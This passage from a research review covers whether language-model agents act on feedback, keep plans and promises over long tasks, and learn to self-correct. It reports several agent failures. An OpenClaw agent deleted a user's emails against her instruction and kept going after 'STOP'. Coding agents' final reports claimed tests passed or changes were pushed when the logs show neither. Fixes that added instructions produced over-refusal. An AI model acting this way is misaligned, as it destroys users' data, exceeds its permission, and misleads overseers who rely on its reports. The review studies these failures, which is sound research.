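Nobody can write such a program for advice, essays or business plans, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in this role, using cases where a revision based on feedback had fixed the planted error and a revision without feedback had not. Asked which of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions was better, it chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. When two responses differed only in the planted error, it had chosen the sound one at least 96.6% of the time. The revisions' other edits, many of them stylistic, apparently distracted it from the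 error.

On real conversations, the judge chose the revision labeled as fixed in just 34% of such cases. That figure is less certain, because human annotators and the model that did the labeling barely agreed about which problems had been fixed (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Such disagreement is a problem for open-ended work, because a loop can't reliably correct errors if its checkers can't agree on what counts as an error.

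### Recent models with tests, checklists and proof checkers

Yen and colleagues gave recent models up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after every failure, and compared the results with five fresh attempts. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 17 to 26 points better when told only that its code had failed. It could evidently find the cause once it knew about the failure, much as models correct errors they had missed when prompted with "Wait". The same feedback changed the results for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

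In a test where answers had to satisfy a long list of hidden requirements, telling models only whether their answer passed did not help them correct it. The table shows, for each of five models, the share of initially failed requirements that it met in its best later attempt.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, five fresh attempts | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and "failed" | 34.4% |
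| A critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The first account predicts this pattern, since repairs doubled only when the critic could identify what was wrong. But some requirements reflected graders' preferences that no model could have inferred, so part of the gain came from learning those preferences.

Models often failed to act on feedback even when it was specific. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 842 revisions from four benchmarks and found that 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback, 34% some and 44% all. Another Claude model agreed with 80% of the labels it checked. In one task, GPT-5.2 had instructions to advise users on side jobs and decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback said the model should have declined, but in every revision GPT-5.2 still argued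 about painting and changed only which side job it recommended.

Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. One faulty prompt gave two functions the same name, and the feedback showed the name the test expected. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted its first program three times. On the fourth attempt it noted the mismatch, called it "a copy-paste error in the main problem header", and kept the old name, possibly because it trusted the instructions over the test.

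Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found one possible reason for such repetition in six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When a tool call fails, agent software normally adds the call and its error message to the context. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment and found that the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The models partly understood the error messages, but their tendency to copy text from the context was stronger. Qwen3 Coder Flash is much larger, so its repetitions may have another cause.

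The evidence from proof checkers is mixed. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* cites an estimate that revising with the compiler's messages is 32 to 128 times as efficient as repeated fresh attempts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a second attempt with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only modestly better than a fresh one. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested programming models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems they had failed to solve, and no form of feedback did better than fresh attempts when both used the same amount of generated text. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the model, as it did in the experiments by Yen and colleagues.

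Some systems are designed to keep a bad revision from replacing a better proof. The system in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) accepts a revision only if it beats the current best proof in a comparison, and returns to fresh attempts when progress stops. In *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026), where models rewrite proofs that already work, the software always keeps the best verified version. A bad revision then wastes only computing time, even if the model doesn't recognize that it is bad.

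### Errors that survive good feedback

The first account explains why specific feedback usually works better than a bare verdict, but it doesn't explain much about why errors remain after someone has identified them. The second account covers some of these errors, such as Qwen's unchanged function name and Maverick's return to options already identified as wrong. In other cases, a model may be unable to carry out the repair, as probably happened with base-16 multiplication, or it may make the requested change and break something else. Yen and colleagues found that many revisions satisfied all the feedback but still failed because they violated a requirement that the previous attempt had met, especially in tasks with many requirements.

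Researchers could test whether a model is unable to repair an error or fails to use feedback by giving the same repair instruction in two conditions. In one, the model would revise its own failed answer. In the other, a fresh copy of the model would receive that answer as someone else's work. If the fresh copy made the repair much more often, the original model must have had the ability and not used it. If both failed equally often, the repair was probably too hard or the instructions were unclear.

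## Whether plans and promises hold over long tasks

In the experiments on single decisions, the text that changed a model's action usually came shortly before that action. An agent that works for hours may write a plan or a promise hundreds of tool calls before it matters. By then, file contents, error messages, new requests and the agent's own later text have filled the context.

An agent might promise to ask before deleting files and, two hours later, delete a folder without asking. The promise may have dropped out of its context, or it may still be there but have less influence than the rest of the context. The agent may also have had a good reason to change course, such as a later instruction from its owner to clear that folder. The action log would show the same deletion in all three cases. Saving a copy of the promise would help an agent that had lost it, but not one that still had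 it in context. An agent whose owner had changed the instructions shouldn't have kept the promise. In each case the agent could have done what it said, unlike the chatbots without a scheduler that Tang and colleagues studied.

### Statements that drop out of the context

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. When a long run approaches the limit, agent software often has the model summarize the work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. This is called compaction. The summary has to omit most of the details, and an instruction like "don't delete anything yet" is easy to omit because it is short and may have been irrelevant to the last hundred steps.

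Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described a case like this in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails without asking. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

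Yue's weeks of testing gave her little information about this risk, because the test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction. An agent that keeps an instruction in every short run can still lose it in the first long one. The instruction came from Yue, but compaction can drop a model's own promises in the same way.

Compaction doesn't explain everything that happened. Yue sent several messages within about three minutes, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue finally ran to the computer to stop it. Her messages were new, so an earlier summary can't have removed them. Either the software had not yet passed them to the model, or the model had them in its context and continued anyway.

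The diagnosis also comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested standing instructions to be proactive were to blame, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but thought she might have missed something. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete emails.

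Some systems store old text outside the context and search it when it might be relevant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TriggerBench* that the search can fail even when the text is in storage. In their test, a user mentions something in passing, such as a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and then talks about other things for a while. When the user later writes "I've arrived," the assistant should mention the cello. A search for text similar to "I've arrived" is unlikely to find the cello, because the two messages have no important words in common. In other versions, the user has already dealt with the problem, and the assistant should not mention it.

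| What GPT-4.1 could use | Reminds the user when it should | Stays silent when it should |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 55.0% | 76.8% |
| Earlier messages found by search | 48.4% | 62.6% |
| Important facts always in view, plus search | 64.6% | 54.7% |

Keeping selected facts permanently in the context made GPT-4.1 more likely to remind users, but also more likely to give needless reminders. A system that protects promises from compaction could have the same problem with promises that no longer apply.

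### Statements that are present but outweighed

The same test shows that a fact can stay in the context without affecting the response. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly about the earlier fact, leading models answered correctly about 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. When not asked, the models were less likely to use the fact as the conversation grew from about 2,500 to 40,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder 73.4% of the time at the shorter length and 51.2% at the longer. For GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, the rate fell only from 98.2% to 92.6%.

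This got worse when the user's last message also asked for something else. In those cases, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder 91.6% of the time in short conversations and 78.3% in long ones. The model still had the fact but seems to have prioritized the explicit request.

The comparison has the same weakness as asking models about rotten food outside the game of NetHack, because a direct question reveals which fact matters. The users' remarks also weren't instructions, so a model could have recalled the cello but treated a reminder as unnecessary. GPT-5.2's high scores partly reflect a tendency to give reminders. In short conversations where the problem was already solved, it gave a needless reminder 56% of the time.

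*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) comes closer to testing promises, because its agents have definite tasks to carry out later. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its delayed tasks is due. A task may be due at a set time, such as 21:00 for taking medication, or when something happens, such as an appointment slot opening. The list of possible actions also contains decoys, and some tasks change or disappear during the week.

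The score takes account of both missed tasks and actions that were not due:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks).

An agent that completes 60 of the 81 tasks and takes 20 wrong actions scores 120/(120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%. Liu and Gabriel ran eight models through the same week with different aids.

| Aid | Average score | Wrong actions, all models |
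|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| A to-do list that the agent keeps up to date | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders that the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

These reminders prompted the agent to consider checking sources such as the clock or email, but didn't restate its tasks. The automatic reminders lowered the average score because they led agents to take many actions that were not due.

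The apparent lead of optional reminders over the other aids comes mostly from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models gained an average of 1.5 points from optional reminders and 2.4 points from the to-do list. Each model went through the week only once with each aid, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The to-do list puts the agent's intentions in front of it at every step. If agents had failed mainly because they lost or couldn't easily find old intentions, the list should have helped more than it did, unless the agents kept it badly. Many failures had a different cause. Some tasks became due because of information in a source other than the clock, such as a new message, and an agent that remembered its promise could still miss that it was due if it didn't check that source. Even with optional reminders, agents completed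 only 10.0% of these tasks.

Later systems handle some of this work outside the model. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes software that stores each intention as a structured record and uses ordinary code to handle changes and cancellations. Small models using this software beat the best published results from large ones on PM-Bench. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that separates noticing that a task may be due from deciding whether to do it, and reports gains over earlier memory systems.

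Models can also break a promise immediately, before anything could have dropped out of the context. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files by opening each one individually, though they also had a tool that could process all the files in one batch. With the default wording, the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of sessions and followed it in none of the 60. They were able to follow it, since they did so after a single correction in all 30 sessions where Shin tried one.

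The wording of the request greatly affected compliance. Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", so it is unclear how explicitly the models had been told the rule. When the request included "do NOT batch read", compliance averaged about 66%, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. Mentioning a deadline the next day raised it to about 75%, which is odd, since a deadline gives a model more reason to take the shortcut. The correction may have worked by clarifying the rule rather than by giving more weight to a rule the models already had.

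Compliance also varied with the type of procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions when asked to, but masked personal data before analyzing it in only 4%, even though that task offered no batch tool. Shin argues, much as the fourth account does, that training rewards what models write rather than the steps they take. Shin also proves that a reward based only on text can't distinguish a model that keeps its word from one that doesn't. Shin concludes that a gap between promises and actions is inevitable, but the proof doesn't show that training will produce a model that breaks its word.

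### Errors that lead to more errors

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵗ. That chance falls to one half after

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. A small improvement in reliability therefore makes much longer tasks possible.

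Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan of its own, because each word determined the next step. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake by turn 15.

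To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Very large models handled long, error-free histories well, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

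This is probably because a model trained to continue text treats its earlier answers as a pattern to follow. Gumaan similarly found that very small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after it had failed. Sinha and colleagues didn't test promises, but the same tendency could lead an agent to break one. If an agent promises to ask before deleting folders and then deletes one without asking, its context contains both the promise and a more recent example of breaking it.

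Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, and the software had removed the reasoning from previous turns. This fits the file-system experiment, in which the agent's latest reasoning mattered much more than its older reasoning. But if a model's earlier mistakes have little effect on what it does later, its earlier promises might have little effect too.

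Removing old turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason first. But in a real task, those turns may contain instructions that still apply. Yue believes her agent lost her instructions this way. Software that removes old errors therefore needs a separate way to keep instructions and promises.

### Plans that developers give to programming agents

Developers of many programming agents put a plan in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined how closely agents follow such plans in 21,120 runs on real software problems. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and run tests to check the change. The model didn't write this plan, so it is not a stated commitment, but researchers can change it and observe the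 effect.

They measure compliance as the cube root of three scores multiplied together:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out. Order is the largest share of planned phases that first appear in the right sequence. Focus falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that finds the relevant code, changes it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for focus, so its compliance is about 0.63.

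Of the four models tested, Devstral-small kept most consistently to the four phases in order, although it often added steps. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still worked through mostly the same phases and fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The two DeepSeek models often went straight from finding the code to changing it, and their success fell much more, especially DeepSeek-R1's.

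The plan therefore had more effect on the success of models that followed it less closely. Similarly, of the invented cautious and reckless agents, the one that kept more promises would mostly have behaved well without making them. Devstral-small probably learned a similar routine in training, so its high compliance is weak evidence that the plan was guiding it.

Departing from the plan was sometimes sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the description already showed what was wrong, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Compliance would therefore be a misleading measure of quality here. The model's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

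Sometimes the plan caused the failure. After the researchers excluded bugs with inconsistent results across repeated runs, each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed only without a plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing the code to make that test pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. The agent may also have seen the fix in its training data, which would make the plan look more harmful than it was.

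Models often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. This is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, which produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 of the 497 problems when the plan omitted the reproduction test. Adding a harmless request to summarize the changes at the end caused the same errors in 413 problems. Its poor results in these conditions therefore reflect its sensitivity to the prompt more than the value of a phase in the plan.

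To test whether agents lose track of the plan as the context fills up, the researchers reinserted the plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 became noticeably more compliant, so the benefit must have come partly from something the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders stopped agents from searching unrelated parts of the code. The score wouldn't reflect much of that change, because searching irrelevant files still counts as looking for the relevant code.

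Devstral-small averaged 179 transitions between actions under the standard plan and reliably covered the plan's phases, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 27 and often skipped some, so longer runs don't simply make agents forget the plan. A model's training seems to matter more than the length of the run. On a harder set of problems, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average, as agents kept repeating searches and changes and often never reached the final tests. That comparison used only 31 problems.

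These reminders helped, while the automatic ones in PM-Bench did harm. This is probably because these reminders repeated the plan, which told the agent what to do next, whereas the PM-Bench ones told it to check for new information, which encouraged it to find something to do.

### Plans that agents write in real coding sessions

The best evidence about plans that agents write themselves comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). They analyzed 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, action log and final report. Only 2,646 sessions had both a recoverable plan and a log, so the results on plans apply only to agents that announced one.

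To compare sentences with tool calls, they sorted every planned step and every action into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / |plan|.

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, with gaps allowed. |plan| is the number of planned steps. If the plan is read, write, run and the log is read, run, write, the LCS is 2 (read, then write, for example). The divergence is 1 − 2/3, or one third, although the agent did every planned step, only in a different order.

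Average divergence was 0.357. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps, meaning the log contained no action of the planned type. These figures probably miss many departures from the plan. A step such as "edit the login page" counts as done if the agent edited any file. The typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, and a log that much longer than the plan is likely to contain the planned types of action in the right order by chance.

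Errors in identifying the plans could push the figures the other way. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' text, and when the researchers checked 171 steps by hand, 33 were not in the text. Some were fixes that the agent had described without proposing to make. An agent is less likely to carry out a step it never planned, so these errors can make it look as if the agent broke its plan.

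How far the agent departed from its plan had no detectable link with whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction. Developers change code for many reasons and overlook some mistakes, so later changes are only a rough measure of whether the work was bad.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this result to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that plans are resources for action but do not control it. She held that people use a plan to orient themselves, respond to what they find, and afterwards describe what they did as more orderly than it was. Her critics replied that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions.

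A coding agent often has to plan before it has read the code, so some of its plans ought to change. If an agent plans to rewrite a function and then finds that the bug is in a settings file, the developer is better off if the agent drops the plan. The lack of a link between dropping plans and later corrections fits this view, but a mixture of sensible changes and harmful lapses could also average out to no effect. To tell the sensible changes from the lapses, researchers would have to check whether the agent had already learned something that justified each departure.

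Whether a change is justified also depends on whether the agent only stated a plan or made a promise that someone relied on. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't distinguish plans from promises in their figures, and most of the steps they counted were probably ordinary plans.

### Final reports and confessions

A developer who has been away during a session usually sees the agent's final report and not the log. Reports in these sessions covered about one action in eleven. Some brevity is necessary, since a report that listed everything would be as long as the log. A larger problem is that in some reports the agent described steps it hadn't taken. In one, it wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. In another, it claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command.

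Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether a report resembled the plan more than the log:

lean toward the plan = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|.

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests, but only reads and writes, then reports doing all three. The report's overlap with the plan is 1 and its overlap with the log is 2/3, so the index of how much it favors the plan is the difference, 1/3. Across 2,327 sessions the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally favor the plan. But they favored it more as execution diverged further from it, with the index rising by 0.77 for a change in divergence from 0 to 1.

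Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The index therefore can't be above zero unless the agent has departed from the plan, whatever the agent writes. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove this constraint. They could find out how much of the trend it explains by shuffling the reports among sessions and recalculating the slope.

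A third measure was the share of claims in the reports that the log didn't support. A language model judged the claims that simple rules couldn't match to an action, and the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims, but the researchers found it for only 36%. Because agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.185), they drew no conclusions from the model's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The model's errors mostly favored the agent, which could also happen in other studies that use one model to check another's report.

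An agent's confession after an accident is also a self-report. Suppose an agent deletes an important folder and the owner writes, "I told you not to delete anything. Why did you do it?" The agent may reply that it saw the instruction and ignored it. The model produces this reply the same way it produces other text, by continuing a context that now contains the damage and the owner's complaint, even though the reply sounds like a first-hand account.

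The agent might write the same confession even if compaction had removed the instruction before the deletion. The owner's complaint puts the instruction back in the context, and admitting to having ignored it is a natural reply. The confession would then be false, because the agent no longer had the instruction when it acted. Microsoft Copilot's apology for an answer it had no record of shows how readily a chatbot can accept blame for something it can't check.

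A confession can help identify the cause of an error only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that agents confess to ignoring an instruction in 95% of cases where they still had it and in 95% of cases where they had lost it. The confession then doesn't change the probability of either explanation. A model may retain some information about its earlier computation, but we can't assume that its confession uses that information. Researchers could test this by removing the instruction from saved runs, letting the agent make the same mistake, and counting how often it still confessed to ignoring the instruction.

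The records from before the deletion are much more useful. If the software saved the context, the owner can check whether the instruction was still in it. If it was, a developer can rerun the agent from that point in a safe copy of the system, with and without the instruction, to see whether it made any difference. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion is also worth reading because, unlike the confession, it could have influenced the action.

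## Which remedies work and what they show about the cause

A developer can change the saved context of a failed run and see whether the agent behaves better. If adding a missing fact makes the agent keep its promise, the missing fact was probably part of the cause; if it makes no difference, the cause probably lies elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't work for every remedy. Taking away an agent's permission to delete files prevents deletions whether the agent lost its promise, failed to use it or wrote it only to calm the owner, so the success of that remedy doesn't help identify the cause.

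### Promises that the model has no way to keep

The simplest diagnosis is that the model lacks information about what it can do. That could explain the empty commitments that Tang and colleagues studied, such as a promised reminder from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. A missing tool can also make a promise empty, as when an agent without email access offers to email a summary. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the developer set up the agent, so a checker can detect an empty one immediately.

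An agent with a reminder tool can keep a promise to remind the user only if it calls the tool before its turn ends. Tang and colleagues describe a promise as "unanchored" when the agent could keep it but doesn't make the necessary tool call. They also count it as a failure when a model writes "Done! I've set a reminder" without setting one.

The requests in the study were for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember next time. Each request ran in five setups: one with no tools, one with ordinary tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three that added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In the basic version, the prompt included nothing about what the agent could do after its turn.

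Without tools, the four small models failed in 45.9% of responses. Most of these failures were empty promises (37.2% of all responses), and the rest were false claims to have acted (8.7%). The failure rate was 32.8% with ordinary tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with human staff and 14.8% with a scheduler.

The 45.9% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often chatbots do this in everyday use. Real chat logs contained almost no suitable requests, so just over half of the requests came from handwritten templates. Without tools, models failed on 51.7% of the templated requests and 26.2% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that people considered acceptable. Tang and colleagues calculate that the failure rate would be at least 31.5% even if every such disagreement were a false alarm.

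GPT-6.1 Sol, whose rate was much lower at 4.4%, openly declined or explained how the user could get the result another way in 81.6% of its responses without tools. It also judged its own replies, which may have biased the results in its favor, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### Three fixes and the refusals they cause

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The first adds a short paragraph of facts about the runtime (the software that decides when the model runs), such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds a directive card, which instructs the model never to promise a later action it hasn't scheduled and to say plainly when no tool can do the job. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail.

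A model could avoid breaking any promises by refusing every request, so the study also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the model declined. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the four small models.

| Fix | Failures, no tools (45.9% before) | Failures, scheduler (14.8% before) | Over-refusal, scheduler (7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
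| Directive card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the facts alone removed nearly half of the failures, which means many of the models' promises came from missing information. But 25% of responses still failed with the facts in the context. The card removed most of those failures too, which suggests that some models had the information but used it only when instructed to. This result also fits the fourth account, if agreeing to help is a habit that facts alone don't override.

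Where a scheduler existed, adding facts about when the model runs made no overall difference. The scheduler was already in the models' list of tools, so when they promised a reminder without setting one, they already had the information that they could set it. The added paragraph contains no instruction to call the tool. The unchanged total may also combine two opposite effects. The share of feasible promises without a tool call rose by 6.4 points, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.2 to 13.2), and a fall in impossible promises could have offset that rise.

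The card named the scheduling tools but didn't reduce unanchored promises. Instead, models declined to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting the reply did reduce unanchored promises, but it did so by removing the promise, without changing the tool calls. The user still doesn't get a reminder but now knows that, which is much better than a false promise.

Rewriting is probably somewhat less effective than these figures suggest, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. People who labeled a sample disagreed with 31% of the failures the checker flagged in it, and rewriting an acceptable reply counts as an improvement if the checker no longer flags it. Rewriting's low over-refusal also depends on the setup, since rewriting increased over-refusal by 5.0 points when the agent had a memory.

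Unanchored promises, meaning those made without the necessary tool call, were not very common to begin with. Tang and colleagues found that 7.6% of feasible promises were unanchored, after excluding replies that asked for details such as what time to send the reminder. They write in their summary that this failure remains in every model, but when a scheduler was available, the rate was 0% for Gemma and 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the interval for GPT-6.1 Sol includes zero.

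### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can train a model to revise its answers better. The obvious method is supervised training, in which the model imitates examples of good corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this gives disappointing results and proposed a method called SCoRe. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, then a recent Google model, and tested it on 500 math problems. The model answered each problem and then revised its answer without being told whether the first answer was right.

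| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| Supervised, on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| Supervised, on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

The successful corrections all began with a wrong answer, so the model never saw an example of leaving a right answer alone, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples reduced this problem, but the model also fixed fewer errors. When Kumar and colleagues added these examples to the paired answers, the model stopped changing its answers altogether.

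Supervised training also uses a fixed collection of old mistakes, but the model starts to make different ones as training changes it. In the paired training, the model got better at correcting the first answers in the collection and worse at correcting its own new answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model practices on answers it has just produced. But rewarding right answers isn't enough to teach a model to correct itself, because it can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. This happened when Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts. Both attempts improved, but the second was hardly better than the first.

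SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can therefore earn more only by improving on what it wrote first. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns

bonus = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. If α is 10, fixing an error earns a bonus of 10, spoiling a right answer costs 10, and leaving an answer unchanged earns no bonus.

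A model could exploit the bonus by answering wrongly on purpose and then correcting itself. There is no sign of this, since SCoRe's first answers also improved. Removing the first stage cut the gain from revision from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6.

On math, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. SCoRe therefore mostly taught the model when to keep its answer, which is useful but isn't much evidence that the model became better at finding errors.

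On programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing wrong answers. After training with SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 15.2% of the HumanEval problems on its second attempt, up from 7.9% before, and spoiled correct answers on 3.0%, down from 4.9%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the increase in fixes amounts to about twelve problems.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revising solutions with making fresh attempts, a comparison that many studies of self-correction omit. With a total of 32 solutions per math problem, a majority vote over fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while producing 16 fresh solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points.

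### Successors to SCoRe

Several later methods train the model to check its answer as well as revise it. *S²R* (2025) notes that a model asked to check an answer tends to solve the problem again and compare results. It also builds training examples in which the model checks the answer without doing this. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes training a model to alternate between solving and checking, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning.

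*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) lets the model revise only when its own check finds an error. On a small Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 62.2% on the first answer to 65.2% on the final one. The researchers also rebuilt SCoRe, because its code wasn't public, and their version went from 61.9% to 63.9%. Plain reinforcement learning over two attempts did just as well as SCoRe, going from 62.1% to 64.0%. This casts some doubt on whether SCoRe's two-stage design is necessary, though the original code might have done better.

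Training models to correct their own errors helps newer models less. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model to prefer correct steps, then trains it to flag and fix a wrong step before continuing. Across seven models, the correction stage raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points over training on correct steps alone. The paper suggests that the more recent models gained less because they already corrected themselves more often.

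A model that revises well on its own can still give in to a user who is wrong. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two open models with SCoRe and found that it improved their answers without making them much better at judging objections. In their own method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the argument is right, and answers again. It earns rewards for right answers and right judgments. The penalty is the same for giving up a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction.

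To compare the methods, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of a model the same first answers and the same objections, written by 17 challengers.

| Model and training | Keeps a right answer against a wrong objection | Accepts a right objection to a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, arguing with itself | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
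| Gemma 2 9B, original | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, arguing with itself | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

The models that argued with themselves kept far more of their right answers, but they also rejected many more valid corrections. Qwen mostly became more likely to keep its answer, and its average rose by only 5.1 points. Gemma's average rose by 17.2 points, so it became much better at telling good objections from bad ones. Instructing the original models to keep their answers unless the objection proved them wrong had little effect, so their tendency to give in was evidently not a simple misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

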